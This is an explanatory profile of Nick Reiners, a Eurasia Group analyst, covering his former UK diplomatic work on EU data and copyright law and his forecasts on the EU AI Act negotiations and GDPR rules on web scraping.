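# Nick Reiners, Eurasia Group analyst of European technology policy

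## Education and work for the UK government

Nick Reiners is an analyst of European technology policy at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. He works in Brussels and covers the policies of the European Union and its member states on online platforms, data flows, artificial intelligence, competition and trade. Before that he worked for the UK government, later as a diplomat in negotiations on EU laws.

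Eurasia Group's staff biography of Reiners lists his degrees and government posts. He has a master's degree in physics from Bristol University and another in European politics and public policy from the College of Europe in Bruges, Belgium, and he speaks fluent French. The College of Europe is a postgraduate school known for training EU officials, although many of its graduates who enter public service work for national governments. The World (2016) put its alumni network at 10,000 people and reported that the Foreign Office once stopped another British department from cutting scholarships to the college, for fear of losing influence in Brussels.

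Reiners spent six years working for the UK government. At the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, he was in charge of British policy on the free flow of data and was seconded to the European Commission, the EU's executive. He also worked at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. From 2018 to 2021 he was a diplomat at the UK Representation to the EU, Britain's office for dealing with the EU institutions, which became the UK Mission to the EU after Britain left. He represented the government in meetings of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate and vote on EU laws, including in negotiations on the 2019 copyright reform. He later took part in the UK-EU trade talks. His biography gives dates only for the Brussels post, and it lists his tasks but not their results.

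### How an EU law is made

An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text before it can become law. Each first works out its own version. Negotiators from the two then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in sessions called trilogues, and settle on a compromise, which Parliament and the Council vote on.

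The EU's 2018 law on the free flow of non-personal data took this route. The three institutions reached a political agreement on 19 June, EUbusiness reported. Parliament adopted its position on 4 October, the Council followed on 6 November, and the presidents of both signed the text on 14 November, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1807 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). As a regulation, the law applied directly in every member state. A directive, the other common type of EU law, sets goals that each country must write into its own law by a deadline.

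Most votes in the Council need a qualified majority, which is 55% of the member states (16 out of 28 at the time) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Only votes in favour count towards either figure, so abstaining makes a law harder to pass, as voting against it does.

Ministers cast those votes, but diplomats and officials do most of the negotiating beforehand. They meet in working parties, one for each policy field, and go through the draft article by article. Diplomats act on instructions from home. They explain their government's position, offer wording that would satisfy it, look for other countries that want the same thing, and report home on where a compromise might lie. Disagreements that the working party can't resolve go up to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, which also clears the trilogue compromise before ministers see it. By then the ministers'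 vote can be close to a formality. Agriculture and fisheries ministers, for example, adopted the copyright directive at a meeting in Luxembourg.

Governments can put their objections to part of an EU law on record. The Council of the European Union's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* for April 2019 records that the UK abstained on directives about unfair trading practices in the food supply chain and accessible products and services. The UK voted for the Cybersecurity Act but attached a statement rejecting its reference to the "public core" of the internet. The government argued that a network of networks has no core and that the phrase could encourage countries to break up the internet. Croatia supported the same law but abstained because it objected to the Croatian translation of "cyber". Such statements name the country but never the official who drafted or negotiated them, which is one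 reason an individual diplomat's part in an EU law is hard to trace.

### The free flow of data

A data localisation rule requires anyone holding data to store or process it in a particular country. Some rules do this directly, while others do it indirectly, for instance by requiring computer facilities that an authority in that country has certified. A business that works across several countries may then need separate storage in each, and a cloud provider with no local data centre loses the customer. The usual motive is a fear among inspectors or auditors that they will be unable to get a company's records from a server abroad.

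The 2018 regulation addresses both the rules and the distrust. It prohibits localisation requirements for non-personal data within the EU unless a member state can justify them on grounds of public security and they go no further than necessary. This narrow exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Governments had until 30 May 2021 to repeal existing rules that failed the test, and they must show the Commission drafts of any new ones. In exchange, nobody may refuse an authority access to data because the data are in another member state. An authority that still can't get the data may ask its counterpart there for help.

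Companies can still agree by contract where to store their data. The regulation leaves personal data to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already stops member states from citing privacy to restrict the movement of such data within the EU. The regulation therefore covers data such as readings from industrial machines, farming data and anonymised datasets. It does much less about the related difficulty of moving data between cloud providers, where it calls for the industry to write its own codes of conduct.

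Britain had campaigned for a law of this kind. In May 2016 half of the member states, including the UK, sent a letter calling on the Commission to remove barriers to data flows within and outside the EU, according to The Star's *EU countries call for the removal of barriers to data flows* (2016). Silicon UK's *UK And Half Of EU Member States Back Free Data Flows* presented the letter as a counter to Germany, France and others, which wanted restrictions on storing and transferring data after revelations of mass data collection by US spy agencies.

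The Commission was slow to produce its proposal, and on 13 December 2016 sixteen national leaders, including Theresa May, complained about the delay to Donald Tusk, the president of the European Council. In their letter, which is in the files of the Danish parliament, the Folketing (2016), they accepted that a state might need data localisation for national security or law enforcement and asked for EU legislation against unjustified localisation requirements. The UK later removed the resulting regulation from its own law through the UK Parliament's *Framework for the Free Flow of Non-Personal Data (Revocation) (EU Exit) Regulations* (2021).

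All of these were acts of the government. According to his biography, Reiners was responsible for the UK's policy in this field, but the biography doesn't date that job, so it can't establish whether he worked on either letter or on the regulation.

### The 2019 copyright reform

The evidence for a connection is stronger for copyright, the only EU legislation the biography specifically mentions. The Commission proposed the copyright directive in September 2016 to update rules from 2001, and negotiations ended while Reiners was in Brussels.

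Most of the fight was about who should be liable for what people upload. Under the older rules, a site was generally not liable for a pirated song or film that a user uploaded, as long as it removed the file once it knew about it. The directive now requires large sharing platforms such as YouTube to get licences from the owners of the works their users post or, where they have none, to make serious efforts to keep those works off the site. Young companies with an annual turnover below €10 million are exempt from the heaviest duties. The provision was Article 13 in the drafts and Article 17 in the final text, and campaigners used both numbers.

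Opponents said that no platform could check uploads on that scale without automatic filters, which would also remove lawful material. *EU Member States give green light for copyright censorship* (2019), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reported hundreds of thousands of people at street protests against upload filters and five million signatures on a petition. EDRi was a party to the dispute, as was GESAC, which represents authors' societies and took the opposite view. GESAC's *A major achievement for Europe* (2019) said that technology giants had been free-riding on creative work and that the directive would end an unfair market. Press publishers had a different reason to support the directive, which gave them a new right over the online use of their articles and gave the authors a share of the revenue.

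The directive also covered text and data mining, which drew far less of the public anger. Mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of text or other data. The software usually has to copy the material first, and copying can infringe copyright even if no person reads the copy. *EU adjusts copyright rules to the digital age* (2019), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists mining among the purposes for which the directive makes exceptions to copyright mandatory. One exception covers scientific research. The other is open to anyone, including companies, unless the owner of the work has reserved the right, which City AM's *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition* describes as in effect a digital opt-out. It has since become important to companies that build AI tools.

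Coreper backed the trilogue compromise on 20 February 2019. CREATe's *COREPER backs final trilogue compromise agreement* (2019) noted that Germany's vote had been in some doubt because its justice minister had wanted Article 13 deleted, but Germany supported the compromise. Parliament approved the text in March by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions. According to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2019), Coreper cleared it again on 11 April and the Council adopted it on 15 April.

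The UK voted for the EU Copyright Directive, as did Germany, France and 16 other countries. Mondaq's *Council of the EU formally adopts EU Copyright Directive* (2019) lists Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden as voting against; Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia abstained. The law firm Morrison Foerster put the supporters' share of the voting power at 71.26%, above the 65% threshold. Without Britain, which had about 13% of the EU's population, the directive would have fallen short.

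That vote was the British government's decision. Reiners represented the government in the negotiations, but his biography doesn't specify which articles he handled or what he advised. The directive had little effect on British law. Member states had 24 months to write it into their own statutes, and Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and the Digital Single Market* (2019) pointed out that Britain could choose whether to follow the directive if it left the EU before the deadline, which it did.

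### The trade agreement with the EU

After Brexit, the UK no longer had a seat in the Council or a vote on EU laws, so British diplomats in Brussels had to follow legislation from outside. In the Intellectual Property Office's *IPO attaché in the EU*, the UK's intellectual property attaché at the Mission, a different official who took up that post in 2022, describes an example of the work, which includes tracking EU legislation, explaining British policy and helping to put the trade agreement into practice. Reiners's biography mentions only the negotiations on the agreement and doesn't name the subjects he covered.

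In October 2018 the digital minister, Margot James, told MPs that the government wanted trade deals to include ambitious provisions on data flows and localisation, together with a high level of protection for personal data (Parallel Parliament, 2018). The Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the EU achieved much of this. Both sides committed to ensuring cross-border data flows while keeping their right to regulate (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The agreement rules out requirements to store or process data on one side's territory, much as the 2018 regulation does among member states. It also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions and, with some exceptions, stops governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software.

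Under the GDPR, personal data can move freely to a country outside the EU only if the Commission has found that the country protects it adequately. The Commission makes that finding on its own and can withdraw it. In 2018 the UK asked for a more secure arrangement, according to an account carried by WiredGov. It proposed a treaty on data flows that would keep a role for the British data regulator on the board where the EU's national regulators meet. The agreement instead let personal data keep flowing from the EU temporarily while the Commission decided, as the minister John Whittingdale explained to the Commons in 2021. The Labour MP Daniel Zeichner replied that the government had handed the EU the power to turn the country's data on and off.

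The Commission found the UK's data protection adequate in 2021. Otherwise, companies would have needed special safeguards for data sent to Britain, which the Centre for European Reform's *Why EU-UK data flows have a dim future* (2021) estimated would cost billions of euros. That title has so far proved too pessimistic. The original decisions ran until June 2025, and after a six-month extension the Commission renewed them for another six years, according to ITPro's *European Commission approves data flows with UK for another six years*.

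## Role at Eurasia Group and record in the press

Eurasia Group, which Reiners joined after his time as a diplomat, sells political analysis to businesses and investors. The American political scientist Ian Bremmer founded it in 1998, according to Eurasia Group's *Speaking Engagements*. He wanted to bring political science to investors and corporate decision-makers, according to a company profile in StratML's *About the Eurasia Group*. A fund that holds a country's bonds, for example, may understand the country's debts but need help judging whether its government will last the year.

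Banks and asset managers are an important part of Eurasia Group's market. One of its managing directors handles relationships with them and adapts the research to clients' needs, according to his company biography. The firm also sells help with communications. On a page for prospective clients, it offers to work out with them "how to talk about the issues that matter" and then to start the public conversation itself, using its analysts, events staff and what it calls its "built-in media company". It advertises more than 20 events a year and a newsletter that 43% of recipients open.

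### The geotechnology practice

Reiners works in Eurasia Group's geotechnology practice, which studies how technology and international politics affect each other. According to the firm's *Geotechnology*, the practice's subjects include artificial intelligence, telecommunications, supply chains, "technology sovereignty" (roughly, how far a country can do without foreign technology) and new regulation around the world. The team also follows the competition between the United States and China, and the effects of AI on energy and jobs.

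The analysts divide this work partly by place and partly by subject. According to Eurasia Group, Scott Bade, in Washington, covers US technology and industrial policy and the politics of Silicon Valley, and specialises in transatlantic relations. Carisa Nietsche, who advised the US Defense Department on Arctic policy until 2026, covers telecommunications, technology infrastructure and emerging markets, according to her Eurasia Group biography. Scott Young advises clients on data governance, data localisation and supply chains, and Eurasia Group lists him as co-leader of a working group on critical minerals.

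Reiners covers the EU and its member states, and some of his subjects overlap with his colleagues' work. Young also deals with data localisation, and a technology dispute between Washington and Brussels would concern Bade as much as Reiners.

GZERO Media's article on the AI Act, *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, calls Reiners a "senior geotechnology analyst". The article is undated but must be from late November 2023, since it mentions an agreement from mid-November as last week's news and a negotiating session on 6 December 2023 as still to come. His job title doesn't imply that he runs the practice, since Bade, Nietsche and Young are also senior analysts.

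His Eurasia Group biography does not include his title or start date. He was a diplomat until 2021, so he joined the firm between then and November 2023. The biography was still on the firm's website at the end of March 2026, which is the most recent public evidence that he works there. Whether he has changed rank since 2023 is unknown.

### What clients might want to know about Brussels

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission announced its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X. Pingen (2025), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reported that the Commission found that X had breached three transparency duties. One concerned the blue check mark that X sells to its users. The Commission considered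 the mark deceptive and thought it exposed people to scams, including impersonation. It also criticised X's archive of advertisements, which is supposed to let outsiders see who is advertising what.

A first decision of this kind helps forecasters because it gives them an example of how the Commission uses a new law, where they previously had only guesses. Other platforms can compare their own check marks and archives with the ones the Commission objected to. They also get a first idea of the fines to expect, though only a rough one, because a single case doesn't establish a scale of fines.

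The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that restricts how the largest technology companies may treat their rivals and the businesses that depend on them, such as app developers. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple and Meta more than $750 million between them for breaking it. Fortune (2025) reported that the two companies had 60 days to comply or face further periodic penalties. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, called the decisions "firm but balanced".

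By then the fines were also a trade issue. President Trump had repeatedly complained that the EU's digital laws and taxes were "non-tariff barriers", meaning rules that keep out foreign companies as a tariff would. According to Fortune, he had also put 25% tariffs on EU steel, aluminium and cars, which the EU hoped to negotiate away, and some people feared that it would therefore enforce its digital laws less strictly. The fines showed that it was still prepared to enforce them.

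The dispute continued in July 2026, when Trump responded to a further fine on Google by saying his administration would investigate the EU's penalties against American technology companies and promising to get them reversed. MacRumors' *Trump Vows to Reverse EU Fines Against Apple and Other Tech Companies* (2026) reported that he also planned a "substantial tariff". Threats like this widen the market for advice on European competition law. A German carmaker, for example, has little reason to care how Google treats its rivals unless a fine on Google leads to a tariff on cars.

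Data flows carry a different legal risk, since judges may make the decision. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets companies send personal data across the Atlantic. Like data transfers to Britain, it depends on an adequacy finding by the Commission. The Austrian activist Max Schrems, who brought the cases against two earlier transatlantic arrangements, has promised another challenge. His organisation argues that dismissals of officials in Washington have weakened the American safeguards. If the EU's top court agreed, most of these transfers would immediately lose their main legal basis, according to CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank.

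A company that stores European customers' data in the US would want to know whether the challenge is likely to succeed, roughly when the judgment will come, whether national regulators would order transfers to stop at once or give companies time to adjust, and whether the Commission is likely to negotiate a replacement. Some of these are legal questions, but the last is mostly political, and someone who follows the Commission and the member states every day may be better placed to answer it than a law firm.

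### How the analysis reaches clients and the public

Eurasia Group's biography of Reiners describes what he covers but not his daily work. The best guide to that work is the firm's description of his colleagues. It says Young, for instance, "regularly advises" clients. Firms of this kind usually send subscribers written notes and answer their questions in calls or meetings. Eurasia Group's analysts also speak at executive briefings, large conferences and international summits.

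Most of this is private because clients would have little reason to pay for a forecast that their competitors could read for free. The firm gives some work away, partly to advertise the rest. Its best-known free publication is an annual list of political risks. In *Top Risks 2026*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) ranked a "political revolution" in the United States first and wrote that the AI boom was arriving with "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination". Bremmer is the firm's president and Cliff Kupchan its chairman. Their judgment on AI is not necessarily shared by Reiners, who follows the EU, where there is already a law on AI.

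Eurasia Group publishes some free work with other organizations. *Rewiring Global Trade for Resilience and Growth* (2025), which it prepared with the London Stock Exchange Group, argued that world trade was changing its routes and partners rather than shrinking. It also argued that governments were bringing national security into their economic decisions through tariffs, export controls and restrictions on investment. The report describes the setting of Reiners's work on trade fairly well, but it is a general survey rather than advice on a particular EU law.

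Eurasia Group has also published shorter analysis on its website. *What happens next with Europe’s new regulation of Big Tech* (2020) appeared there within days of the Commission announcing its plans to regulate large technology companies. Its subject is close to what Reiners now covers, but in February 2020 he was still working for the British government.

### Quotations in the press

At least two outlets have quoted Reiners, both on the AI Act. In its December 2023 coverage of the final negotiations, the Associated Press, an independent news agency, quoted him on the chance that the law would not be agreed before the European Parliament elections. The other outlet, GZERO Media, is owned by his employer. According to GZERO, Eurasia Group created it as a subsidiary in 2017 to cover world affairs for the general public. Bremmer is president of both companies, and GZERO's interim publisher,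 Justin Kosslyn, is also a special adviser at Eurasia Group.

GZERO's quotations of Reiners are good evidence of what he thought at the time, but because Eurasia Group owns GZERO, they are little evidence of his standing outside the firm. A GZERO reporter may simply have asked a colleague who follows EU technology policy. When a news organization with no connection to Eurasia Group quotes one of its analysts, the reporter has picked that person over experts at universities, think tanks and rival consultancies. The Associated Press quotation is therefore better evidence that people outside Eurasia Group value his judgment.

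There is no known press comment by him on the DMA, the DSA, TikTok, the fines on Apple and Meta, the trade dispute with the US or Britain's data rules, although most of these fall within his remit. He may well have made some, since subscription newspapers and specialist newsletters cover these subjects closely and search engines often miss names deep inside their articles. Still, one known quotation in an independent outlet isn't enough to call him a regularly quoted commentator.

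Some of his colleagues have clearer press records. According to her biography, Nietsche's analysis has appeared in Politico Europe, The New York Times, the BBC and several other outlets. Young's biography links to a Business Insider article about the American minerals deal with Ukraine. The comparison is a little unfair to Reiners, because Nietsche worked at think tanks, which generally want their researchers in the newspapers, and some of her appearances may date from then. A consultancy earns its money from clients, and an analyst can be valuable to them without appearing in print.

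### Forecasts and preferences

As a diplomat, Reiners represented the British government's position, whether or not he agreed with it. At Eurasia Group, he predicts what other people will do. Neither role requires him to say what he would like to happen, so what he says in either may not reflect his own politics. An analyst who tells clients that the Commission will probably fine a platform is not necessarily endorsing the fine.

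Reiners's comments in GZERO Media concern votes and timing, and don't say whether the AI Act was a good law. Many other people who comment on EU technology law argue for a particular outcome. In the copyright dispute, EDRi wanted to stop upload filters and GESAC wanted platforms to pay authors, and each organisation's predictions of what the directive would do supported its case. Analysts have a fairly strong incentive to keep their preferences out of their forecasts, because an analyst who doesn't risks being wrong, and clients who acted on the forecast may lose money. The incentive doesn't guarantee that they succeed.

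The commercial setting can still influence which questions an analyst asks. Businesses and investors pay for the work, so it will tend to focus on the costs and opportunities a new law creates for companies. Clients care about whether the law protects the people it was meant to protect mainly if that affects what the Commission does next. A reader who wants to know whether the DSA has made social networks safer would need other sources as well, even if every forecast about its enforcement were correct.

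Through its communications business, Eurasia Group offers clients its analysts and its media company, GZERO, as a means of influencing public debate. This raises the possibility that a client could influence an analyst's comments, though nothing suggests that one had any part in what Reiners told GZERO. His biography doesn't name the companies he advises, so an outsider can't check whether any of them had an interest in the laws he was discussing.

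Outsiders can't judge how accurate Reiners's forecasts are. That would take a long run of dated forecasts, preferably with probabilities, to compare with what happened. His clients may have such a record, but the public has only a few remarks about a single law, and even if all of them proved right, it could be luck.

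## What he has said about the EU's AI rules

Reiners's known comments on AI policy date from late 2023, when he forecast whether and how soon the EU would agree on the AI Act, and September 2024, when he explained a problem with an older law, the GDPR, that affects companies training AI models on personal data. He also gave a radio interview in February 2025.

### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its basic idea was to regulate AI according to its use. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. It treats others as high-risk, including software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. According to the Commission, companies must assess a high-risk system before they put it on the market, register it in an EU database and make human oversight possible. The Act sets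 transparency requirements for chatbots and deepfakes, and imposes no new duties on most other AI, such as spam filters.

This scheme had trouble with general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. One such model can be used in thousands of products, some harmless and some high-risk, and its developer may not know about most of them. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, pointed out this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI and Uuk worked on these provisions himself, so he has an interest in giving this account. The official steps he lists are easier to check. Slovenia raised the question in November 2021, when it held the Council's rotating presidency. France, which held it next, proposed treating general-purpose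 models separately. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and asked for binding duties for foundation models.

### The dispute over foundation models

In November 2023, when the EU's AI Act was already in trilogues, France, Germany and Italy agreed to oppose binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish information about their safety tests, but would at first face no penalty for withholding it. The three governments argued that the EU should regulate the applications of AI rather than the technology itself.

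This was a change of course for France, which had pushed for separate rules on these models during its presidency the year before. Since then, researchers had founded Mistral AI in Paris, and GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* describes the French position as an attempt to help firms like Mistral. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha. Apple, Google, Ericsson, SAP and other companies backed the three governments in a letter, warning against regulating AI "out of existence".

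Supporters of binding rules replied that a small company building a product on someone else's model can't inspect or repair the model. If the law covered only applications, that company would be responsible for faults that only the developer could find. Some members of Parliament were furious, and one called the joint position "a declaration of war".

GZERO Media paraphrased Reiners as saying that the three countries could form a blocking minority, and that their intervention made agreement unlikely by the target date of 6 December 2023. It also reported that he saw strong political will on both sides to reach a compromise before the European Parliament elections in June 2024. The reporter wrote that the possible vote would be in the "Council of Europe", a separate human rights organisation, but clearly meant the Council of the EU.

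### Could three countries block the law?

In 2023, Germany had roughly 84 million people, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, together 47% of the EU's population of about 448 million. If all three voted against the law or abstained, the other 24 countries would represent only 53% of the population, short of the required 65%.

The EU treaties also require a blocking minority to include at least four member states, so that three large countries cannot overrule everyone else. If only three governments withhold their support, the law passes even if the countries in favour represent less than 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy therefore needed one more country, and even Malta, with just over half a million people, would have been enough.

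So the statement as GZERO printed it is not quite right, although a reporter shortening a longer explanation could easily have left out the fourth country. The omission makes little difference to the forecast, because three governments of that size can usually find a fourth and rarely need to go as far as a vote. Spain held the Council presidency in late 2023 and negotiated with Parliament on the other governments' behalf. It had no reason to accept a text that the member states might then reject, so the possibility of a blocking minority gave the three countries influence over what Spain could offer. Parliament had voted for binding duties and was unlikely to drop them in a fortnight. The negotiators also still had to settle when the police could use facial recognition.

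The elections, however, gave both sides a reason not to wait. A new Parliament can take over an unfinished law, but it has to appoint new negotiators, who may want to reopen points that their predecessors had settled. In practice the deadline was well before June, because lawyers and translators need weeks to prepare the final text in all the official languages.

### The deal of December 2023

The negotiators met on the afternoon of 6 December, talked through the night and most of the next morning, and stopped without a deal. They returned on 8 December and announced an agreement shortly before midnight. Reiners was right about the date, but only by two days, and anyone who took his forecast to mean a delay of several weeks would have been wrong.

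He was more accurate in expecting that the two sides would want to compromise before the elections. The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August.

No blocking minority formed, but Reiners was right that one might. The outcome was uncertain until shortly before the ambassadors' vote. Germany announced its support only at the end of January, and France held out a little longer.

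The three countries lost on their main demand. The law now requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

They did get something, however. Parliament had wanted all developers of foundation models to identify and reduce their models' risks, but the final law reserves the heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk". These duties include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Very few models had passed that mark in December 2023, and the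 best known of them were American. The Commission can change the threshold, classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, or accept a provider's argument that a larger one doesn't.

The final Act gave providers of open-source models lighter duties, as long as their models don't carry systemic risk. This suited Mistral, which had become known for releasing models that anyone could download. The three governments had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The Act has binding rules, along with a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply.

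GZERO Media later described France's attempt to water down the Act as unsuccessful. That is fair for the demand for self-regulation but a little harsh for the result as a whole. It is hard to tell how much of the result came from French, German and Italian pressure, because the talks were closed and other governments also wanted to limit the burden on smaller developers.

### Web scraping and the GDPR

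In September 2024 Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and other companies published an open letter complaining of "inconsistent regulatory decision making" on AI in Europe. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* quoted Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, who found the letter confusing because the companies didn't explain what was inconsistent. Wallsten also noticed that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hadn't signed it.

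Reiners gave a more specific explanation, saying that, as he understood it, "the GDPR doesn't take a clear view on the legality of web scraping", and that national data protection authorities had therefore reached slightly different conclusions. The article's examples, the Netherlands and France, appear in square brackets inside the quotation, so the reporter added them. Reiners also said Meta had stopped training its AI on EU data after a request from the Irish authority.

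Web scraping is the automated copying of material from websites. Developers of language models scrape enormous amounts of text, and much of it contains names, opinions and details of people's lives. The GDPR protects this information even when anyone can read it online. A company that wants to use it needs one of six legal grounds. The best known is consent, but a developer that has copied billions of pages has no way to contact the people mentioned in them to ask for it. Developers therefore usually rely on another ground, "legitimate interest".

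Legitimate interest involves a test with three steps:

1. The company must have a real and lawful interest, for example in building a chatbot that answers questions accurately.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could do the job as well with less data, or with anonymous data, it fails.
3. Its interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect. Someone who posted about an illness in a patients' forum ten years ago probably didn't expect to help train a chatbot.

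The GDPR contains the legitimate interest test but doesn't apply it to scraping, so each authority had to do that for itself. The Dutch authority said in May 2024 that scraping by companies and private individuals was almost always illegal. It had long held that a purely commercial interest could not be legitimate, so most companies would fail the first step of the test. The French authority was more permissive in draft guidance a month later. It accepted that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest if they took precautions, such as leaving out websites full of sensitive information, deleting data they didn't need and not scraping websites that refuse it.

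"Slightly different" was, if anything, an understatement, because a developer could follow the French guidance carefully and still break the law as the Dutch authority understood it. Part of the disagreement ended soon afterwards, in October 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a commercial interest can be legitimate. The case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors. A company relying on such an interest still has to pass the other two steps of the test.

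### Meta's pause and what followed

Meta's own dispute was over its plan, announced to its European users in the spring of 2024, to train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. This wasn't web scraping in the usual sense, because Meta already had the posts on its own servers. But Meta also relied on legitimate interest, so it faced the same three steps. It could notify its users and offer them a way to object, which a developer scraping strangers' websites can't easily do.

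Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its main supervisor under the GDPR. The commission asked Meta to wait, and Meta agreed in June 2024. Taylor Wessing (2024) reported that Meta had complained that the regulator's requests hindered the training of its language model. Privacy campaigners, who had filed complaints against the plan in eleven countries, saw the pause as a success.

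The Irish authority then asked the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, for a common position. In December 2024 the board published an opinion confirming that developers can use legitimate interest to train AI models. It listed circumstances that count for or against them, such as where the data came from and whether people knew their data were online. It did not approve or prohibit web scraping in general. The opinion narrowed the disagreement Reiners had described but did not end it, because it left national authorities to judge each case.

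Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training, with a simpler form for users who wanted to object. A German consumer organisation sought an injunction, but a court in Cologne refused, and training began at the end of May after a pause of almost a year.

The Commission proposed a more general solution in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. PwC's *EU's Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain* traces the package to concerns that EU digital laws had become too fragmented and complex, a complaint similar to the one made by Meta and its co-signatories. According to Faegre Drinker's *The European Union's Digital Omnibus and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the proposal would make it easier for businesses to justify training AI on personal data by writing into the GDPR that developing AI can be a legitimate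 interest. Businesses would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and people would have an unconditional right to object. The first step of the legitimate interest test would become simple, but authorities could still disagree about the third, which is the weighing of interests.

The package contained separate proposals to change the GDPR and the AI Act. The law the Council approved in June 2026 covers only the AI Act, so it doesn't settle the question of scraping.

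### The Paris interview and the present timetable

On 10 February 2025 Reiners discussed the AI Action Summit in Paris with Marco Werman, a host of the American public radio programme The World. It was his second known appearance in an outlet independent of Eurasia Group, after the Associated Press. The World's three-sentence summary of the broadcast, *AI summit in Paris focuses on innovation, investment and de-regulation* (2025), describes the EU and India as playing "catch-up" with the United States and China while concerns about safety "take a back seat", but it doesn't attribute either judgment to Reiners.

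He has made no known public comment on the code of practice for general-purpose models, the delay of the high-risk rules or the enforcement of the AI Act.

The Commission proposed the delay in the Digital Omnibus. It blamed member states' slow preparations and said companies needed more time, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The European standards bodies had also missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, objected that someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model and never know it.

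On 29 June 2026, the Council gave final approval to amendments to the EU's AI rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect in July and gives the new dates for high-risk systems. Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025) gives the old dates.

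| Rules | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes nude images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
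| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had resisted in 2023, are in force well before most of the high-risk rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and order them to withdraw a model from the market. Most of the large providers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed the code of practice, according to Uuk. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must show in other ways that they meet the duties the code would have covered.
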